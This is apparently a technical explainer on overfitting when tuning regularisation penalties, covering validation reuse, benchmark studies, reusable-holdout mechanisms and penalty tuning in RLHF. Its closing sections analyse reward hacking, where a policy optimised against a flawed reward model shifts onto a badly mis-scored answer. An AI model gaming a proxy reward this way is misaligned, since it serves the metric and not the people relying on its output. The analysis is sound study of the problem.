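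Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off before the searches reached 500 settings. The statistical model leaves out interactions between the factors, such as whether cross-validation helps more when data are scarce. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that with so many runs even negligible effects are statistically significant.

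They also compared random search with two Bayesian methods, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 settings scored by ROC AUC. The Bayesian methods had 9 and 21 per cent higher odds of overtuning, but the typical loss was about a quarter smaller. HEBO's final choice was also closer than random search's to the best setting it had tried, by 0.002 in ROC AUC. In another 2025 comparison, on 64 data sets, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn found that Bayesian search had a larger validation gap than random search but slightly better test performance.

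None of these runs used hypergradients, so the 10 per cent figure does not apply to gradient tuning, which uses the validation data at every step and often tunes far more hyperparameters. Bayesian search also adapts to the validation scores, but usually with few hyperparameters. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, gradient tuning overfitted and random search mostly did not. This evidence is more direct, but it covers only a few tasks.

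### Why reused benchmarks kept their rankings

If validation misleads this often after a few hundred trials, public benchmarks might be useless after thousands. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and gathered 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

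Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set was associated with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. If later models had mainly fitted the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

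Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts: fitting the old test images, differences between the old and new images, and chance in the new sample. Chance could account for only about one point. To examine the differences between images, they drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often human workers had to agree that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched ImageNet's level of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the strictest. Small changes in how people select images can therefore explain the whole drop.

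The experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because this would create a validation gap without changing the ranking or causing a wrong choice.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner test because it randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) analysed 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Public and private scores usually agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point.

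Some signs of overfitting did appear. In many competitions, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would predict, most clearly among the top submissions. However, with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and similar submissions tend to show the same gap. The large gaps came from unusual competitions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, another had about 4,000 examples from just seven people, and in a third the public and private test data came from different distributions.

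Many researchers still accept this conclusion. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with reused benchmarks. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues instead that entrants can easily overfit the public scores, but some of its main examples are competitions picked for their unusually large gaps.

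Deliberately tuning to the public score can still change a result. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons with close to 2,000 participants, the team that ranked first on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

Small test sets are more vulnerable to overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent entries each had a true accuracy of 50 per cent on such tasks, the best would score about 69 per cent by luck. Real entries resemble each other, so the actual effect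 would be smaller.

The benchmark results and the overtuning results are compatible, mainly because they come from very different amounts of data. Among the runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed, those with 500 examples and a single split had only 100 for validation. ImageNet researchers tuned on 50,000 images, which makes the noise in a score about 22 times smaller.

The benchmark studies also compared models that differed more than the candidates in a search over λ. The ImageNet models ranged from about 21 to 83 per cent accuracy, so half a point of noise barely affects their overall order. In a search over λ, the last few choices may differ by a tenth of a point, and overtuning depends on their order. Ranking errors among nearly equal models are common but usually make little difference to accuracy. For example, the most accurate model on the original ImageNet images ranked third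 on the new ones, but it tied with the new leader at 72.2 per cent after rounding.

Similar mistakes among models may protect benchmarks too. Recht and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 models got the same images wrong, which reduces the noise in comparisons between them. They suggest that researchers might also train too narrow a range of models to exploit a test set fully, or pay attention only to clear improvements. They could not tell which explanation was right. Neither of these last two habits would reliably protect a gradient search over thousands of penalties, which follows small improvements automatically and can reach models that no researcher would have tried.

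### When the validation loss measures the wrong thing

More validation data would not help if the loss measures something other than what the developer wants. Language-model developers usually choose weight decay by the validation loss after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, even though they will train the model further before anyone uses it. In a 2026 study, Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helps later fine-tuning, and they measured how much the best values for the two stages differ.

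They pretrained models with Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures on either 20 or 140 tokens per weight. The first ratio uses computing power efficiently, and the second is closer to how developers train small models for wide use. For each combination, they varied only the weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and averaged the results.

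| Model | Tokens per weight | Weight decays tried | Best by pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

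In four of the five groups, pretraining loss was lowest at a smaller weight decay than the one that gave the best fine-tuned results. The exception is the largest model, for which Han and colleagues tried only three values. The standard value of 0.1 never gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Pretraining validation loss and performance after fine-tuning conflicted most clearly for the OLMo-2 model with the longer training. The loss was 2.6088 at a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. A developer choosing by this loss would pick 0.1, but the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 were noticeably better after fine-tuning.

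The advantage of stronger weight decay persisted at three pretraining learning rates and across 216 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and fine-tuning weight decays. Han and colleagues also reported it for five tests of language understanding and common sense, and for fine-tuning that taught models to respond safely to harmful requests.

They suggest several reasons for the better fine-tuning. Models with stronger weight decay represented a text's topic and sentiment in a form that a linear classifier could read more easily. Some of their attention matrices, which determine how the model relates words to each other, had a simpler structure. The gap between training and validation loss was also smaller. These are correlations, so any of them could be a side effect rather than a cause.

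Pretraining loss is still useful for ruling out bad settings, since models with a much higher loss, such as those with a weight decay of 10, also did badly later. Stronger weight decay can also lower test scores before fine-tuning. The OLMo-2 model with the longer training averaged 61 per cent on the five language and common-sense tests at a weight decay of 0.1, 60 at 0.3 and 56 at 1.0. Han and colleagues caution that for much larger models or much longer training, the lower pretraining loss may outweigh the gain in fine-tuning. They did not test reinforcement learning, which many developers use after fine-tuning.

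A developer could instead choose weight decay by the validation loss after fine-tuning, which is closer to the quality that matters. Each candidate value would then require both pretraining and fine-tuning, and a hypergradient would have to account for how pretraining weight decay affects the weights through both stages. The choice would also depend on the developer's fine-tuning tasks, and the model's eventual users may have different ones.

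## Procedures that limit what tuning learns from held-out data

Even if the validation loss measures the right thing, the search can fit its noise. Developers can reduce this overfitting by changing the search or by restricting how much anyone running it can learn about the held-out data.

### Tuning fewer penalties

The simplest procedure is to tune fewer regularisation strengths. By the earlier estimate, a network with one λ for each of 16 layers loses about 16 times as much to validation noise as one with a single λ. Sharing a λ takes no extra computation, but it assumes that all the weights under it need similar shrinkage.

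A model can have many different penalties even if the developer tunes only one or two numbers. AlphaDecay, for example, sets each module's weight decay from a statistic of its weight matrix, so the developer only has to tune the overall level on validation data. A developer could also make log λ a linear function of layer depth and tune its intercept and slope.

### Penalising the penalties

Bao and colleagues proposed regularising the outer problem in the same way as the inner one. The search then minimises

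L_val(w*(λ)) + (μ/2)|λ|²

where μ sets how strongly the extra term pulls the hyperparameters towards zero. They proved that this term lowers κ, the power of the number of steps in their bound on the validation gap. An ordinary squared penalty on the weights lowers the bound in a different way, by reducing how sharply the loss responds to the hyperparameters.

Bao and colleagues tested both penalties on their two earlier tasks, tuning a network's first layer and weighting mislabelled images. Either penalty alone usually reduced overfitting, but neither was better overall. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one. They suggest that once one penalty has dealt with the overfitting, the other mainly raises the validation loss. The method also requires more data, because they chose the penalties' coefficients on another held-out set as large as the validation set.

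Neither task involved tuning penalty strengths, where this formula can do harm. A λ of zero means no regularisation, so pulling λ towards zero makes the model more flexible. In the earlier one-weight example, tuning chose λ = 0.5 when λ = 1 was best on fresh data. Adding the outer penalty with μ = 0.5 lowers the choice to about 0.41 and raises the excess loss on fresh data from 0.125 to 0.20. Pulling each log λ towards a trusted default or the average of the others would make more sense, but this assumes that the default or average is roughly right.

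### Stopping the search early

Bao and colleagues' bound also grows with the number of steps, which is a reason to take fewer. Whether stopping early helps depends on where the search starts. In the one-weight example, it can help the search from λ = 3, which overtunes, but can only hurt the search from λ = 0, which does not. Starting with a strong penalty is therefore safer, but it does not guarantee that stopping early will help. If noise had moved the validation minimum above the best λ instead of below it, the search from λ = 3 should have run to the end.

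Makarova and colleagues (2022) developed a stopping rule for Bayesian search that compares the improvement still possible under the search's statistical model with the noise in the cross-validation score. Schneider and colleagues tested the Bayesian method HEBO with and without this rule. In runs that overtuned, the rule reduced the typical relative overtuning by about a quarter. They call this effect small and note that HEBO and five-fold cross-validation had already limited overtuning. The rule also requires an estimate of the noise in a cross-validation score, and no unbiased estimator of that noise exists.

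Another option is to choose which candidate to keep using a separate selection set. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which this made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Makarova's rule needs a kind of statistical model that gradient tuning lacks, so the simplest choice for gradient tuning is to fix the number of steps in advance.

### A new split for every candidate

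Most tuning software scores every candidate setting on the same split of the data. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, instead drew a new random split for each candidate. A fixed split can happen to make a whole region of bad settings score well. With new splits, some candidates get easier validation examples, but each good setting has its own chance of scoring well.

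If a share α of the data is used for validation, reshuffling multiplies the covariance between two candidates' scores by α but leaves the noise in each score unchanged. With the usual share of one fifth, the scores become much less correlated. According to theory and simulations, this helps when the loss is nearly flat around its minimum and the candidates' errors were already only weakly correlated, but hurts when the errors are strongly correlated. Reshuffling should hardly affect five-fold cross-validation, because every example is used for validation once, however the folds are drawn.

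Models trained with neighbouring values of λ usually make strongly correlated errors. In the earlier example of two classifiers that differ on 2 per cent of examples, the worse one appears better about 13 per cent of the time when both are evaluated on the same 1,000 validation examples. This rises to about 34 per cent if each is evaluated on a separate random draw of 1,000 from a pool of 5,000.

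Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling in the runs that make up the reshuffling collection, and retrained each chosen setting on all the data. When they tuned for ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier scores positive examples above negative ones, a reshuffled single split gave about the same test performance as five-fold cross-validation with a fifth of the training runs. With the logistic loss, reshuffling rarely helped and usually hurt when data were scarce. This makes reshuffling less promising for gradient tuning, which needs a smooth loss such as the logistic loss.

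Schneider and colleagues also found that, in these runs, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by 23% with a single split and ROC AUC, and brought the final choice 0.006 closer to the best setting tried. It also widened the validation gap by 0.055, because a candidate can now win partly by drawing the easiest examples. Across all metrics and ways of splitting, however, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely.

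Nagler and colleagues tested random and Bayesian search, but not gradient search. A gradient search that used a new split at each step would follow the average hypergradient over many splits, much like cross-validation. But it would have to refit the weights from scratch at each step, because weights carried over from the previous step would already have been fitted to some of the new validation examples.

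### Holding out more data, then retraining

A developer who holds out more data for tuning can then fix the penalties and retrain on the training and validation sets together, as Lorraine and colleagues did. This takes one more training run, and the developer can no longer use the validation examples to evaluate the final model because it was trained on them.

Retraining assumes that the tuned penalty still suits the larger training set, but the penalty is usually somewhat too strong. Ridge regression has a simple correction, which is only a starting point for a neural network. The best λ stays roughly constant as the data set grows if the training loss is a sum over examples, but shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples if the loss is an average. With an averaged loss, a λ tuned on 12,000 examples should therefore be about a quarter smaller for 16,000.

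### Nested cross-validation and a test set used once

Nested cross-validation tests the whole tuning procedure on data that the tuning did not use. With five outer folds, the developer holds out one fifth of the data, runs the entire search on the rest, including the inner cross-validation, and scores the chosen model on the held-out fifth. The developer repeats this for each fifth and averages the scores to estimate how well the procedure works on fresh data.

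With 100 settings and five folds, ordinary cross-validation takes 500 training runs. Nested cross-validation with five outer folds repeats that search five times, which takes 2,500 runs, plus five to refit the winners. The five searches may choose different penalties, so the estimate describes the search procedure, not any one λ. To get a final model, the developer runs the search again on all the data. The estimate is valid only if the search includes every decision that depends on the labels. Choosing the model's inputs using all the labels before the search would make it invalid.

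A test set used once requires no extra training runs, but its examples are unavailable for training and tuning. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, says how accurate the result is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score on n examples is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of its expected value. For 4,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 2.1 percentage points. It applies only to a model chosen without the test set.

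### The reusable holdout

In long projects and competitions, people often need to query the same held-out data many times. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that this adaptive reuse can make a classifier seem much more accurate than it is. They simulated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random inputs and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. They kept only inputs that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scored over 63 per cent on the held-out data.

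Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. It has a threshold T and a budget B, and handles each query, such as a request for a model's accuracy, as follows:

1. Compute the score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score plus random noise, and reduce B by one.
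4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out data unless a model has overfitted the training data. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out example changes the probability of any set of answers by only a small factor. This limits how closely the analyst can fit individual examples. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout with T = 0.04 prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the inputs informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

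In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them count against the budget. But the constants are impractical. The theorem requires about 36 million held-out examples to guarantee answers within 5 points for 50 queries with a budget of seven. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and added less noise in their experiments.

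Thresholdout is also poorly suited to large networks, which often score much better on their training data than on other data. The gap between the training and held-out scores would then exceed the threshold on each query and reduce the budget. The theorem allows another estimate in place of the training score, so a developer could instead compare the score on an ordinary validation set with the score on the protected data.

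### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards. It stores the lowest loss reported so far. If a new submission's loss is lower by more than a step size η, the Ladder reports the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old value. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the reported value can fall only about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. An entrant who makes small random changes and keeps those that seem to help learns nothing from gains below η.

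The Ladder's guarantee deliberately covers only the best loss so far, because other researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries about n examples. With a suitable step size η, the Ladder's error after k submissions is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If exact scores are reported instead, the error can grow like √k. No mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n).

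Blum and Hardt also built a version that needs no choice of η and releases a score only after a statistically significant improvement. In a deliberate attack, its scores stayed close to the true ones, while Kaggle's usual mechanism quickly lost accuracy. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, its leaderboard was very close to the official one. The theoretical margin is still wide, at best about 18 points at 95 per cent confidence for 50 submissions and 5,000 examples.

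### One bit per query

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a version of the Ladder that returns no scores, only one bit per query showing whether the model beat the best so far. It stops after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

To derive the bound, we hold the training data and the random seeds fixed. The search then depends on the validation data only through the bits it receives, so each possible sequence of bits leads to one model. In principle, we could produce all these models without any validation data by feeding the search every sequence in turn. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each model, and the probability that a given model's validation loss differs from its expected loss by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²).

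The next step is to count the transcripts. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. With 50 queries, the model at the j-th improvement depends only on which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possibilities is

N_j = 49 choose (j − 1)

The probability that any of these N_j models is off by more than ε is at most N_j times the probability for one. Suppose we allow a total failure probability of 5 per cent and divide it equally among seven improvements, so that δ = 0.05/7 for each. Setting 2N_j·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

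ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ)/(2n))

With 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold simultaneously with at least 95 per cent probability. The number of transcripts grows by a factor of 14 million, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If each of the 50 queries instead returned an exact accuracy, which could take 5,001 values, the same argument would give a margin of about 21 points.

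Hoeffding's inequality is loose for accuracies close to 0 or 100 per cent, which vary less from sample to sample, so Bertran and colleagues also derived a tighter version for accuracy. At an accuracy of about 94 per cent, it reduces the last margin from 4.7 percentage points in each direction to 2.5 below and 2.0 above.

The developer must set both limits before the search starts, since choosing them afterwards would invalidate the count. The bits must also be the only information about the validation data that reaches the model, so the bound fails if the search can read the validation examples or starts from a pretrained model whose training data included them.

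The main drawback is that the search cannot distinguish a large improvement from a tiny one, although this did not reduce performance in Bertran and colleagues' experiments with AI research agents. A random search over 50 settings finds about 4.5 improvements on average, so a limit of seven is usually enough. A gradient search that improves at every step would reach that limit after seven queries.

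### What a hypergradient reveals

A gradient search also needs more information than the one-bit Ladder provides. Each component of a hypergradient is usually a 32-bit number, so one hypergradient for three penalties can carry up to 96 bits about the validation data, and 50 of them can carry up to 4,800. With 5,000 validation examples, the counting argument gives a margin of about 8 points after one step and 58 after 50. If 50 million weights each have their own penalty, a single step can carry up to 1.6 billion bits, and the bound is too large to be useful.

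These margins are worst cases. Unlike the stability bounds, counting bits does not take into account that replacing one of 5,000 examples usually changes an average very little. Still, a simple way to reveal less by this count is to use only the sign of each gradient component. Three penalties then require three bits per step, and the margin after ten steps is about 5 points. The search would have to move each log λ by a fixed amount, because the sign does not give the size of the slope.

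Clipping and noise limit the influence of each validation example. The developer computes a separate hypergradient for each example, scales it down if its size exceeds a limit C, averages the results and adds random noise. This is practical for three penalties because dw*/dλ depends only on the training data, so the developer can compute it once for each penalty and then combine it with each validation example's gradient.

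Replacing one of m examples changes the clipped average by at most 2C/m, so modest noise can hide the change. With enough noise, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome of the whole search by at most about 5 per cent. In that case, the theorems of Dwork and colleagues imply that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the chosen model's accuracy on 5,000 validation examples is too high by 5 points or more.

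With three penalties and 50 steps, the standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.57C to each component at every step. The clipped hypergradient is never larger than C, so many steps would go the wrong way, although some of these errors would cancel over the search. With ten steps instead of 50, the standard deviation would be only 0.11C. With millions of penalties, the noise would hide almost every component.

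Clipping without noise does not give this guarantee, but it limits how far one unusual example can move λ in a single step. It can also bias the search if the few examples with large hypergradients are the ones that matter. Dwork and colleagues did not test penalty tuning, so these noise levels are calculated from their theory, not measured.

### A protocol for three penalties and 20,000 examples

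Every guarantee in this section assumes that future data resemble the held-out data. The margins cover chance variation in the sample, but not a change in where the data come from. Recht and colleagues found a drop of 11 to 14 points on new ImageNet images, far more than the 4.7 points the one-bit Ladder allows.

Under that assumption, the following protocol would suit a classifier with 20,000 labelled examples and three penalties, such as one for each third of a network's layers. The split sizes are a reasonable compromise but haven't been proven optimal.

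1. Before training anything, write down the validation loss, the three groups of weights, the default penalties, the starting points and the number of steps.
2. Split the data at random into 12,000 examples for training, 2,000 for tuning, 2,000 for comparing models and 4,000 for the final test. Keep related examples, such as several from one person, in the same part.
3. Train a baseline model with the default penalties.
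4. Tune the logarithms of the three penalties by hypergradient on the 2,000 tuning examples. Run three searches of 30 steps each, starting from different strong penalties. If training takes only seconds, use five-fold cross-validation on the 14,000 training and tuning examples instead.
5. Compare the baseline and the three tuned models on the 2,000 comparison examples through a one-bit Ladder, starting with the baseline. Limit it to eight queries and four improvements, which leaves up to four queries for later ideas. The margin on any winner's accuracy is at most 4.6 points, but comparisons between similar models are more precise. If two models differ on 2 per cent of examples and their true accuracies are half a point apart, the worse one wins about 6 per cent of the time.
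6. Fix the winning penalties and retrain on all 16,000 examples outside the test set. If the training loss is an average over examples, first multiply each penalty by 0.75.
7. Score the retrained model once on the 4,000 test examples, and report this score instead of any validation score. The 95 per cent margin is at most 2.1 points, and about 0.9 points if the accuracy is near 90 per cent.
8. If the score is too low, collect a new test set before tuning again. The old test examples can join the training data.

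## Tuning penalties in reward models

The safeguards described so far rely on future data resembling the held-out data, which is rarely the case for a reward model. When developers use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, the policy's answers change, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training or validation data. Developers therefore set some penalties to regularise the reward model and another to keep the policy close to the model it started from.

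### The preference loss and its penalties

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score, r, instead of text. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard loss for one example as

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely a person is to prefer each one. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives that preference a probability of 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

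The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores lowers the loss further. Unless something limits them, the scores can therefore keep growing as long as training continues.

Developers regularise reward models in several ways. They can use weight decay, as in any other network. They can also penalise large rewards by adding a multiple of r² to the loss. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses such a term, but its printed formula subtracts it, presumably by mistake, since that would favour large scores. Hidden-state regularisation adds a text-generation loss to keep the network's internal activations useful for language while it learns to score. The weight on this loss is another regularisation strength, λ.

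Many developers also train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. This may be too cautious, since eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained used two passes.

The earlier hypergradient formula applies unchanged to weight decay in a reward model. For example, suppose one answer in each pair cites a source, and the reward model has a single weight w, added to that answer's score. People prefer the answer with the source in 80 per cent of training pairs and 70 per cent of validation pairs. Without a penalty, the fitted weight is 1.39, which predicts exactly 80 per cent. With a penalty of ½λw², the hypergradient at λ = 0 is −0.87, so tuning raises λ until it reaches about 0.12, where the weight is 0.85 and the prediction is 70 per cent.

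### The penalty that keeps the policy close

When developers train the policy, they usually maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. β is thus a penalty strength, like λ, but it applies to the policy.

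*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those of an initial policy. The reward model learned from the initial policy's answers, so it is most accurate on similar ones. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. The paper instead proposes penalising the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes little.

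For each prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, also uses:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that π_β is the only policy that maximises the objective. It rewrites the objective as β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β), where its own β is the inverse of the one here. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_β.

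Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. A penalty on reward size shrinks the scores, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model at the same β. A developer who changes that penalty should also retune β, or rescale the scores to a fixed spread. Held-out accuracy can't be used to detect the change in scale, because doubling the scores leaves every ranking unchanged.

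In published experiments, researchers set β by convention or by trying a few values. Malik and colleagues used 0.05, following earlier work, and checked some results at 0.0325. Wen and colleagues set it to zero. No well-known work seems to use hypergradients to tune β or a reward model's weight decay, reward-size penalty or hidden-state penalty. Unpublished examples may exist, since it is mathematically possible.

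### Bilevel methods tune the reward itself

Researchers who study learning from human feedback use hypergradients to tune the reward's own parameters rather than regularisation strength. In *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024), the inner problem trains a policy under the current reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward so that its predicted preferences match people's labels. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) also places reward design in the outer problem. The penalty in its title is for leaving the inner problem unsolved and is unrelated to regularisation.

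The direct term of the hypergradient, which was always zero for λ, can be nonzero for a reward parameter, because changing the reward changes its predictions even for a fixed set of answers. The indirect term arises because the changed reward also trains a different policy, which produces different answers for people to compare.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, compute this hypergradient without the Hessian. Their inner problem includes a reward for varying actions, weighted by a fixed temperature τ, and the best policy again has an exponential form. They differentiate that form directly, whereas an earlier method by Chakraborty and colleagues had to invert a Hessian. They prove that the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best previous method.

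These methods collect preferences on answers from the trained policy, so a flaw that the policy exploits can show up in the data. But they need new labels whenever the policy changes. The indirect term also has the side effect of lowering the outer loss when the policy moves towards answers for which preferences are easy to predict, as well as when the reward predicts preferences better.

Tuning the penalty may add nothing when the reward is also learned. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) learn a reward from ordinary data instead of preferences, with a fixed weight λ on the variety of the model's outputs. For normally distributed data, they prove that the best reward is proportional to λ, so doubling λ doubles the best reward and leaves the trained model unchanged.

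### The hypergradient for β

With an ordinary reward model, the scores are fixed before policy training begins, so β does matter. Suppose we choose β to maximise the policy's average value of some score g, which could be the reward model's own score or people's ratings. The formula for π_β gives the hypergradient in a few steps. Taking logarithms,

log π_β(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

As β increases, r(y)/β changes at the rate −r(y)/β², and log Z changes at the rate −E[r]/β², where E is the average over the policy's answers. Therefore

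d log π_β(y)/dβ = −(r(y) − E[r])/β²

Raising β makes answers with above-average rewards less likely and the others more likely. To get the change in the average of g, we multiply by π_β(y)·g(y) and add up over all answers:

dE[g]/dβ = −Cov(g, r)/β²

The covariance, taken over the policy's current answers, is positive when answers with higher rewards also tend to have higher g.

If g is the reward model's own score, the covariance is the variance of r, which is never negative, so the hypergradient is never positive. Lowering β therefore raises the average score unless all the answers score the same. Tuning would keep lowering β until the penalty was gone, just as choosing λ by the training loss selects λ = 0. Held-out prompts do not prevent this, because the argument applies to each prompt separately and so to any average over prompts.

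If g is an independent measure of quality, tuning lowers β while the covariance of g and r is positive, raises it while the covariance is negative, and stops where it is zero. But a separate measure may not be independent enough for this to work. If g and r rank the possible answers to a prompt in the same order, their covariance cannot be negative, however much the scores differ. A second reward model trained on the same preferences may share the first one's mistakes, and tuning β on its scores could then weaken the penalty far too much.

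*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, which it calls the hacking threshold. This cannot hold for every measure of quality. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each higher-scoring answer is far rarer than the one before. As β falls, the policy favours each answer in turn, so its average true value rises, falls and rises again, and a gradient search can stop at the first peak.

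### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the starting model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, their reward scores are 0, 1 and 3, and their true values are 0, 1 and −5. The reward model is right about the first two answers and badly wrong about the third. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs of different answers from that policy that the reward model ranks correctly.

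| β | Probability of third answer | Average reward score | Average true value | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 98.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 1.05 | 0.24 | 55.3% |
| 0.25 | 87.9% | 2.75 | −4.28 | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the hypergradient is −0.29 for the reward score and −0.07 for the true value, so weakening the penalty slightly would raise both. At β = 0.5, the hypergradients are −2.2 and +4.1, so weakening it slightly further would raise the reward score but lower the true value. Tuning on the true value would stop at about β = 0.87, where the policy gives the third answer 1.7 per cent of the time.

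The collapse is sudden because the effect of β is exponential. The third answer starts out 399 times less likely than the second, but its reward is 2 points higher, which multiplies its relative probability by exp(2/β). The two answers become equally likely at about β = 0.33, and at β = 0.25 the third is seven times as likely as the second.

Held-out preferences collected from the starting model give almost no warning of this. About four in 1,000 pairs of different answers include the third answer. Even if every label is correct, those pairs contribute only about 3 per cent of the validation loss, so tuning the reward model's λ on that loss would do little to correct the mistake.

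Reweighting old answers does not solve the problem either. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) expresses the policy's gain in true reward as the covariance, under the starting model, between the true reward and the ratio of new to old probabilities. In principle, a developer could use this to estimate the gain at any β from the starting model's answers. But at β = 0.25, the ratio is 879 for the third answer and 0.3 for the second, so the estimate depends almost entirely on an answer that appears once in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of not including it. In such a sample, true values and reward scores are identical, and tuning would remove the penalty.

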